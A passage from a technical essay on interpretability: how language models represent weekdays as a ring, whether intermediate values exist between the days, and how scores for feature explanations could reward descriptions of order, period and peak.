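$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(2t-1)}}$$

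With k = 5, the formula's value rises smoothly from 1% at the start to 8% a quarter of the way along and 50% at the middle. The formula would also apply to "cat" and "chair", which have no intermediate values. The order of the changes is also partly built in, because the curve passes through Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Fitting the curve through the days in a shuffled order would show how much of the result depends on their calendar order.

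### Seven minima of sensitivity

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested the same kind of curve at an earlier point in the network. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, with 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each in seven versions. They fitted a curve σ through the seven average states at layer 2 and moved the state at the weekday token along it:

$$x(u) = a + \sigma(u) - c_{\text{day}}$$

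Here, a is the original state, c_day is the average for the day in the sentence, and u is the position on the ring. The effect was then measured at the end of the sentence.

In Llama, moving the state at constant speed produced a step-like response, with the output changing slowly near each day and quickly between days. The same movement at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The researchers found the same difference on Wurgaft and colleagues' question prompts, where moving the weekday token's state at layer 2 produced steps and moving the answer's state at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The steps became more pronounced as more layers processed the altered state.

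Next, they measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change to the layer-2 state affects the state in a late layer. Earlier research had found that a model's natural states tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. The sensitivity map for Llama had seven minima, one at each day of the week. The minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

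The table compares sensitivity between the days with sensitivity at the days. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama | Mistral | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from its centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

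The effect along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral. The spokes come from the combined measure, where the difference is only 12% in Llama and almost zero in GPT-2 XL.

The pattern may arise because the model has to choose between seven weekday words in its output. But weekday words had only about 2% of the next-token probability in these sentences. When the researchers excluded those words from the output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear.

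### Times of day, uncertainty and web text

If the gaps between the days represent something, some inputs should produce states in those gaps. Gupta and colleagues tried three kinds of input on Llama.

The first was clock time, in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. The shifts were in the direction that Engels and colleagues observed, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If noon were at each day's position and midnight halfway to the next day's, 11 pm would be about 24 degrees ahead of noon. Modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

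Llama represents the hour, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane. To find which direction it uses, the researchers gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and changed the model's state at the weekday token. If the ring works like a clock, moving the state halfway to a neighbouring day should change the predicted hour by about 12 hours. It changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). A step of equal length in the off-ring direction that separates early from late changed it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other.

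Another test used sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, the state at the final full stop moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the ring. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

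Finally, the researchers took 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday. They used about a third to find the weekday plane and analysed the other 32,799. In a raw plot, the gaps between days look well filled, because points typically scatter around each day by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 of a radius apart. An explainer that saw this plot could reasonably report a continuous ring.

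To find the source of the scatter, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states. This removes any shift that the context applies equally to all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. Subtracting an average doesn't remove a rotation around the ring, so it would still have been visible if contexts had regularly turned the days towards their neighbours.

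### What the controls leave open

The sensitivity results are the hardest to interpret. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six models using short pieces of ordinary web text, so plateaus aren't specific to weekdays. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that low sensitivity at a single point does not distinguish natural states from artificial ones. They also found a barrier of high sensitivity between pairs of natural states picked at random from unrelated documents. A barrier between Monday and Tuesday may therefore show only that both are natural states.

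Gupta and colleagues leave an obvious control for future work, which is to run the test on a quantity that really is continuous, or at least has many steps. For example, one could fit a curve through the average states for characters 20, 40, 60 and so on of a line, then measure sensitivity at characters 30 and 50, where natural states also exist. If sensitivity dipped only at the fitted points, the test would be detecting where the curve is accurate rather than whether the variable is continuous.

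The time-of-day result is more convincing because the measured positions and the steering agree. But Engels and colleagues saw their shift in Mistral, while Gupta and colleagues report angles only for Llama. Comparing the size of the shifts with the size of those from "very rainy" also doesn't show that their direction is meaningless, since early and late hours moved the days in opposite directions. The steering test shows that Llama doesn't use the shift to predict an hour, but it could use it for something else.

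The other two inputs have gaps in coverage. Neighbouring days are the most natural place to look for uncertainty, but their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The web excerpts end in a weekday or, for comparison, another capitalised word, so the test would have missed a state between two days if it belonged to a lower-case word such as "weekend". The evidence against a continuous scale of hours is therefore strong for Llama, but the broader claim that nothing meaningful lies between the days is still provisional.

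### Orders that a computation does not need

A model can also represent an order well and then calculate without it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, even though a circle of months is easy to find at the word "August". The model combines the month and the interval at the end of the prompt at layer 18, but probes don't reliably find a circle at that position until layers 22 to 25.

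The strongest evidence comes from transplanting part of the state from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. After the August question, the model tended to answer 14. The numbers 9 and 21 would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, since both lead to September, but the transplants produced different numbers. Across all the month questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month.

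This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving its state around the circle. The two results are compatible if the model uses the circle to identify the starting month or day, then converts this into a number. Moving the state to another day would then change the answer even though the model never rotates anything. Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the models may also differ.

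The same distinction applies to orders that don't repeat. In September 2026, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The states for the numbers lie on a curve, but replacing the state's component along one straight direction was often enough to change which number the model chose. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two representations:

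$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. Neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these comparisons into a single answer.

In this task, the model uses the order of the numbers without needing the curve. Hindupur and colleagues show that these directions are sufficient but don't claim that they are necessary, and they studied only one operation. The curve does matter in the line-break task that Gurnee and colleagues studied, so a description of the shape a model uses should specify the task.

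### Checks for an explainer or agent

#### Intermediate stimuli

The most informative check is to test inputs whose true values lie between those used to fit the ring or curve. For months, these could be dates such as 3 March and 28 March. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for text-to-image models. It takes five ordered attributes for each concept, uses the first and last to find a steering direction, and has separate prompts for the middle three. The middle states deviated substantially from the straight path, which the endpoints alone could not have revealed.

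A quantity with real intermediate values can pass this kind of check. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long series of random numbers and trained probes to recognise the average of each series. They could construct the probe for an average of 350 from the probes for neighbouring values such as 300 and 400, without retraining. They contrast this with categories such as cats, dogs and horses, where one wouldn't expect interpolation to work.

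For a ring, an agent can plot each intermediate input's measured angle against its expected angle. A slope near 1 supports a continuous scale, and a slope near 0 supports separate states. Llama's clock times shift by at most about a quarter of the expected amount.

An agent that can see only individual features should also check the neighbouring day's feature. Suppose that each day's feature has activation max(0, cos θ − 0.5), where θ is the angle from that day, and that "late on Tuesday" moves the state 6.3 degrees towards Wednesday. The Tuesday feature would fall only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the Wednesday feature would rise from 0.12 to 0.21. If the Wednesday feature had a higher threshold, it might stay at zero, so a zero activation would not prove that the state hadn't moved.

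#### Controls unrelated to the order

Each temporal modifier needs a non-temporal counterpart with the same number of tokens, such as "very rainy" for "very early". The agent should test both on all seven days and average each modifier's angles across the days. A modifier that pushes every state in the same direction turns some days clockwise and others anticlockwise, and on an evenly spaced ring these turns nearly cancel. If the agent tested only Monday, it could mistake such a push for movement around the week.

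The agent should compare the directions of the shifts as well as their sizes. If the ring represents time of day, "very early" and "very late" should move the days around it in opposite directions by amounts that match the hours, and words about the weather should have no consistent effect.

#### Steering

To test whether the model uses intermediate values, the agent needs a tool that moves a state along a path in small steps. It should start in an early layer, because a smooth change near the output could be a mixture of two answers. The prompt should require an answer that would reveal the intermediate value, such as the hour. Steps of the same length in a random direction show how much any disturbance changes the answer. A path between two unordered categories shows what the method produces when there are no intermediate values.

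The agent shouldn't report separate states based on step-like behaviour alone, since plateaus may produce steps for continuous quantities too. It should give more weight to where real intermediate inputs fall.

#### Wording the result

The table gives a sample wording for each strength of claim, using the weekday ring.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| The categories lie in order | The explainer or a program recovers the order with the names hidden | "One state per weekday, in calendar order around a ring" |
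| The model represents intermediate values | New inputs fall at the predicted positions, and controls do not | "Weekdays around a ring, with times of day at matching positions between them" |
| The model uses intermediate values | Moving part of the way changes the output by the matching amount | "Weekdays and times of day around a ring; moving towards the next day makes the model predict a later hour" |

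For Llama-3.1-8B, only the first wording has good support. A fuller label would be "one state per weekday, in calendar order around a ring; time of day lies mostly in a separate direction". If the explainer has results for a particular task, it can add them, for example "for questions about later months, the model adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating around the ring of months".

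## Scoring an explanation that claims an order

A careful label such as "numbers, strongest at multiples of ten" takes more work than "numbers", so explainers will produce it reliably only if it gets a higher score. With the usual scores, the gain is small or zero. We can check this by hand for the invented feature with activation max(0, cos(2πn/10)).

### Three explanations of one feature

Suppose that three explainers describe the feature as follows:

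- "round numbers"
- "numbers ending in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2"
- "numbers, peaking at multiples of ten and falling off on both sides"

The top examples suggest the first label. The second lists every active last digit but gives no gradation, and the third gives the order.

Suppose first that explanations are scored by detection, and that the silent texts contain numbers ending in 3 to 7, so a scorer can't succeed just by looking for a number. If the activating texts come only from the top of the activation range, they all contain multiples of ten, and the label "round numbers" gets a perfect score because it fits all of them and none of the silent texts. If the activating texts come evenly from the five active digits, the same label finds only one in five. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts accepted and the share of silent texts rejected, is then (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6.

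The third explanation is the most informative, but on detection it can at best tie with the second, which is a plain list. It ties only if the scorer treats the activation as reaching zero within three steps of a multiple of ten. If the scorer instead treats the activation as falling until the midpoint between multiples, it also accepts numbers ending in 3, 4, 6 and 7, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.6.

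Correlation with the true activations separates the three. Over the ten last digits, the activation is 1 for 0, 0.81 for 9 and 1, 0.31 for 8 and 2, and zero for the rest. The mean μ is 0.324 and the standard deviation σ is 0.381. If an explanation predicts 1 for a share p of the digits and 0 for the others, and the chosen digits have a mean activation of μ₁, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mu_1-\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

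"Round numbers" selects one digit in ten, with μ₁ = 1, so r = (0.676/0.381) × 0.333 = 0.59. The list selects half the digits, with μ₁ = 0.647, so r = (0.324/0.381) × 1 = 0.85. The third explanation scores 1.0 if the scorer reproduces the curve exactly.

| Explanation | Detection, top examples | Detection, all active digits | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ending in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
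| Peaks at multiples of ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is a best case, because the label doesn't give the width of the peak. A scorer that predicted a linear fall to zero at the third step would get 0.99, and one that predicted a linear fall to the midpoint would get 0.92.

A category can also score higher than the full list does. "Numbers ending in 9, 0 or 1" gets 0.94, because the two digits it leaves out are only weakly active. It explains 89% of the variance, compared with 72% for the full list. A description of the gradation can therefore improve the correlation by at most 0.06. The results are similar for other invented features. For the feature that rises evenly from 1 to 100, "numbers above 50" gets 0.87. For the feature that peaks at character 62, "49 to 75 characters into the line" gets 0.93 on lines of 150 characters.

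Simulation scores normally cover every token in a text, and most tokens aren't numbers. If numbers are rare and their last digits are equally common, the plain label "numbers" gets 0.65, so most of the credit is for telling numbers apart from other tokens. "Round numbers" gets slightly less, at 0.63. The full list gets 0.92 and the exact curve still gets 1.00, so the curve's lead over the list shrinks from 0.15 to 0.08.

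A lead of 0.08 would be undetectable for a single feature. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a Pythia feature for algebraic equations that received five nearly identical explanations from five draws of examples. The explanations' simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while their detection score was 0.650 every time.

### Evidence on what the scores respond to

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests most directly whether scores reward an explanation for getting the order right. Zhang and Wang built 80 synthetic features and gave each a correct explanation and one that swapped the high and middle activations. Both explanations pick out the same active inputs, so a yes-or-no score has no basis for preferring either. Yes-or-no scores, including one like fuzzing, ranked the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features, while a score based on predicting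 binned activation strengths did so for 67.

Their own measure, DAME, succeeded on all 80. A judging model receives three texts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ranks them using only the explanation. The score is the share of rankings that are completely correct. Across more than 600 SAEs, the average score was about 62% for the features that contribute most to the total activation and 64% for the others.

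The 17% expected from guessing is too low a baseline for testing order. The low group can include texts on which the feature is inactive, and a judge with a good category label could always put those last and order the other two at random, which would give 50%. The averages are therefore weaker evidence that the explanations describe degree. The high and medium texts may also be too similar to rank. The explainer sees the 20 texts with the strongest activations, the high group holds the next 20, and the medium group holds the 20 after that. For the period-ten feature in a large corpus, all 60 would contain multiples of ten.

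#### Labels that are too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics with two checks. One check removes half of the inputs that a correct concept covers, and the other adds random inputs until the concept covers twice as many. A sound metric's score should fall in both cases. Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both checks. Balanced accuracy failed the second because its score fell for only 54% of real neurons.

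The label "numbers" has this problem. Suppose that numbers ending in one of the five digits that activate the feature occur in 0.1% of texts, and all numbers occur in 0.2%. If the silent texts are chosen at random, the label matches every activating text and wrongly matches about one silent text in a thousand. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, only 0.0005 below a perfect score, even though it covers twice as many numbers as it should.

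Correlation also fails the second check if half of the texts are the ones that activate the feature most strongly and half are random, the mixture Bills and colleagues used in the original simulation method. A better statistic therefore helps only if the texts are also better chosen.

#### Succeeding without the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested a simple rule that ignores the explanation and relies only on how a pipeline builds its test items. On fuzzing, this rule could do better than the language models that read the explanation.

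The cause is that silent texts carry more marks than active texts, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In an active text, Neuronpedia's pipeline marks every token with at least 30% of that text's maximum activation. In a silent text, it marks as many tokens as are active in an average active text, rounded up. Chen tried a rule that was given the number of marks on the silent texts and answered "yes" to any text with a different number. Over 1,001 stored runs for 500 GPT-2 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A second rule, which estimated this number from the marks themselves, scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

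Simulation sets also contain cues that can raise a score without an explanation. In 91.3% of Neuronpedia's stored snippets for these features, the activation peaks at the ninth of 17 tokens. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gives a correlation of 0.732 without using an explanation. Current versions of Delphi don't centre the snippets by default, but they always mark the same position in silent texts, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978.

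These results don't show that the scorers use the cues. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that the marks didn't reveal the answer, the balanced accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama scorer changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. But the absolute score can mislead, because a fuzzing score of 0.9 may look excellent and still be lower than what counting marks would achieve.

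Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation and the scores from shuffled explanations do not. On text windows cut at random positions, a commercial decision model called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so scorers can pass the shuffling test.

An order claim needs a stricter shuffling test, because swapping in a random explanation changes the category as well as the position. For the feature that peaks at character 62, the test should swap in a neighbouring feature's label, such as "peaks about 40 characters into a line". If the score hardly falls, the original label scored well because it mentioned line position rather than because it gave the right position.

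### Raters who see the whole range

People can also grade explanations, but most studies show them only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead estimated the correlation over all inputs for neurons in two image models. Having three raters label every image for one explanation would cost about $600, so they looked for a cheaper way to get the same estimate.

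They mostly showed raters the images likely to influence the correlation, such as highly activating images that a cheap vision model predicted would match the explanation, and then reweighted the answers to correct for this selection. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so the researchers also combined the ratings with the vision model's prediction. With 90 images and two raters per image, each explanation cost $0.72 to evaluate. In the 2026 version, *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues put the total saving at about 40-fold, from 13 times fewer images and three times fewer ratings per image.

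Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.19, while two methods based on large language models got about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because Linear Explanations was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the full range of activations, while the language models wrote overly specific descriptions of the strongest inputs. Correlations were low for every method, and the study did not include language-model features.

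The raters still answered yes or no to whether a concept was present. For the period-ten feature, even perfect yes-or-no answers could correlate with the activations at no more than 0.94. A better task for order would show raters two texts and ask which one the explanation predicts will activate the feature more. If each answer still cost $0.004, 30 pairs with three raters each would cost $0.36. If raters still erred 13% of the time, independently of each other, the majority would be wrong on about 5% of pairs.

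### Measures that would reward order

All of the following measures use a sweep. The explanation "numbers" therefore gets no credit, because it predicts the same activation at every point in the sweep. The table applies several of these measures to the period-ten feature. It also includes the shorter list and a deliberately wrong explanation that names the right five digits but reverses their strengths, with 8 and 2 strongest and 0 weakest.

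| Explanation | Detection | Correlation | Rank correlation, active digits | Three-way ranking | Gain over best category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ending in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Ending in 9, 0 or 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exact curve | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed curve | 1.00 | 0.59 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

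The reversed curve gets a perfect detection score and the same correlation as "round numbers", although everything it adds to the list of digits is false.

#### Rank correlation on held-out values

A scorer reads the explanation and predicts an activation for each value. The measure then compares the order of these predictions with the order of the true means. It does not test the exact shape, so an explanation that describes the shape only as "falling off on both sides" can still get a perfect score.

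The calculation should exclude values where the feature is inactive. Over all ten digits, the plain list of the five active digits gets a rank correlation of 0.93, almost as high as the exact curve, because most of the pairs to be ordered contain one active and one inactive digit. Similarly, Spearman correlation failed both checks in the study of 18 metrics because it gives most of its weight to the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept.

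An alternative is to ask three-way questions. If each question takes one number from each active level, such as 40, 41 and 42, the plain list scores no better than guessing. Zhang and Wang needed 150 to 200 GPU-hours on older hardware to explain and evaluate over 28,000 features, or roughly 20 to 25 seconds per feature.

The weakness of both scores is that an explanation can do well by naming only the values that activate the feature most strongly. For example, "numbers ending in 9, 0 or 1" gets a rank correlation of 0.91 without describing any gradation.

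#### Error in the peak or phase

For a bump-tuned or periodic feature, one can ask how far the stated peak is from the true one. On a cycle of length P, the error is the shorter way round:

$$e = \min\big(|\hat p - p|,\; P - |\hat p - p|\big)$$

Guessing at random gives an average error of 2.5 for last digits and 1.7 for weekdays. This measure takes the least compute, since it needs only one short language-model call to extract the number from the explanation.

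The error in the peak's location is also the easiest score to game, because the top examples often reveal the peak. "Round numbers" implies a peak at 0, so its error is zero. An explanation that gives a period of five instead of ten would also have no error. The period and the width therefore need separate scores. Dividing the error by the width of the peak also helps, because an error of five characters matters a lot for a feature that responds to ten positions in a line and very little for one that responds to 60.

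#### Prediction of values the explainer has not seen

Suppose an explainer receives the line-position feature's activations only at every tenth character, and they are 0.14, 0.61, 1.00, 0.61 and 0.14 at characters 42, 52, 62, 72 and 82. The true activations are 0.32 at character 47 and 0.88 at character 57. A scorer can calculate both from a label that gives the peak and width, but would probably predict 0 and 1 from the label "52 to 72 characters into the line".

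An explainer could game the score by copying the five measurements into its answer. Drawing straight lines between them gives 0.37 and 0.80, nearly as good as knowing the curve. A length limit makes copying harder, and Zhang and Wang allow 15 words. For trends and periods, testing beyond the original range works better, because interpolating between 0 and 99 can't give a value at 251. Holding back part of an existing sweep requires no new runs of the model, but testing beyond its range does.

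Some failures will come from the feature rather than the explanation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the real examples, so most were not just bad imitations. Before testing an unseen value in a new sentence, one should therefore check that the feature activates when the sentence contains a value already known to activate it.

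#### Gain over the best category

The last measure asks how much of the variation that no category can explain is explained by the label. If R is the correlation between predicted and true activations, and R_cat is the correlation for the best possible category, then

$$G = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{R^2 - R_{\text{cat}}^2}{1 - R_{\text{cat}}^2}\right)$$

with R² set to zero if R is negative. To find the best category, a program sorts the values by mean activation and tries every cut-off between strong and weak. As when locating the peak of a bump, it should do this on half of the templates and calculate G on the other half.

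For the period-ten feature, R_cat² is 0.89, and only the exact curve gets any credit in the table. An explanation that led the scorer to predict a straight fall over three steps would get 0.83, while one that led it to predict a straight fall to the midpoint would get zero. G is therefore strict and rewards explainers for stating the width. It is undefined for a feature that is a category, such as one active only on Monday, and unstable for features close to that. An explanation can also get a high G without naming an order, by listing the level for each digit.

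Rank correlation and G work best together. A label with a high rank correlation but no gain either has the right direction and a poor shape or is only a well-chosen category, and reading the explanation is enough to tell which.

### Structured descriptions

Some of the difficulty comes from writing explanations in free text, because two scorers can draw different curves from "falling off on both sides". A formal language could remove this ambiguity. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents one for feature descriptions, modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

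The description language has three basic elements: a symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches anything in a category. For example, `[:field days of the week:]` matches any day of the week. Descriptions can also restrict a pattern to a context, join patterns in sequence, offer alternatives or make an element optional. On GPT-2 features, these descriptions scored 0.81 on detection, compared with 0.86 for the better of two ordinary methods. They were much more consistent, however. Given different examples of the same feature, the explainer produced an identical description 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the ordinary methods.

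The language has no element for degree, order or period. A field can contain free text, such as "numbers above 50" or a list of last digits, but a match is always yes or no, so the language can't express that 10 should activate a feature more than 11. Boggust and colleagues developed the language by surveying thousands of features on Neuronpedia and stopped when it could describe all the features they had examined. They probably judged those features mainly by their activating examples, in which case they would have seen few orders.

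One GPT-2 feature in their user study responds to weekdays, but more strongly within full sentences. Given only the weekday field, many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature slightly. But the ordinary description, "days of the week indicating specific events", led them to write longer phrases with higher activations. The researchers suggest that continuous scores could give a fuller comparison of description methods.

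Linear Explanations, the method that did best with the human raters, can already express degree by describing a neuron as a weighted sum, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat". The period-ten feature would be 1.00 times "ends in 0", plus 0.81 times "ends in 9 or 1", plus 0.31 times "ends in 8 or 2". This is exact, but a reader has to notice that the weights form a wave, and a feature that rises from 1 to 100 would need a hundred terms.

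A small extension to semantic regexes would be more compact. After the category, the description could name a variable, a shape and the shape's parameters (direction for a trend, peak and width for a bump, period and peak for a cycle). For the line-position feature, this would be "any token; characters since the last line break; bump; peak 62; width 24". A program could then calculate the predicted activations, which would remove the scoring model and its noise. The form would need an option for "no order". Explainers could report only the listed shapes, so the form should supplement a sentence of ordinary text, not replace it.

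### A test set for explainers

No one appears to have compared explainers on a published test set of features with known ordinal or cyclic tuning. Zhang and Wang's 80 synthetic features come close, but they test scoring methods, with explanations supplied in advance. The numeric functions in *FIND* test explainers, but their inputs are bare numbers.

Three kinds of material could fill the gap. The simplest is a text version of *FIND*, with hidden rules. The second is real networks with known contents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes work that compiles simple programs into a model's weights, so that the model exactly implements the program. A compiled program that counts open brackets would give units whose tuning is known by construction. The third is real SAE features with measured tuning curves, such as the Llama feature that peaks near character 62. These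 are the most realistic, but the measured curves are only as reliable as the sweep that produced them, and a different variable might explain the activations better.

The set should contain pairs of features with the same top examples but different patterns elsewhere. It would pair the period-ten wave with a detector of final zeros, the evenly rising feature with one active only on 100, and the bump at character 62 with a feature active only at that position. An explainer given only the top examples can't distinguish the members of a pair, so it can get at most half of them right on average, and any result clearly above 50% would have to come from other evidence.

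With 60 pairs each for trends, bumps and periods, the set would have 360 features. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so one run at that rate would cost between $140 and $610. An accuracy near 50% on 60 features has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the test could detect large differences between explainers but not small ones. Each explainer should run on the same features under four conditions: with top examples only, with a wider sample, with a finished sweep, and with tools to run its own sweep. A model that succeeds only with the finished sweep can recognize an order in results it is given but can't find one by running its own sweep.

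Cycles across features need separate test items, which could reuse the ordering test with hidden names. The score could be the share of neighbouring pairs that the explainer gets right. On average, a random arrangement gets a third of the pairs right for the seven days of the week and 18% for the twelve months. Some groups, such as seven fruits, should have no cyclic order, and the correct answer for these is that there is none.
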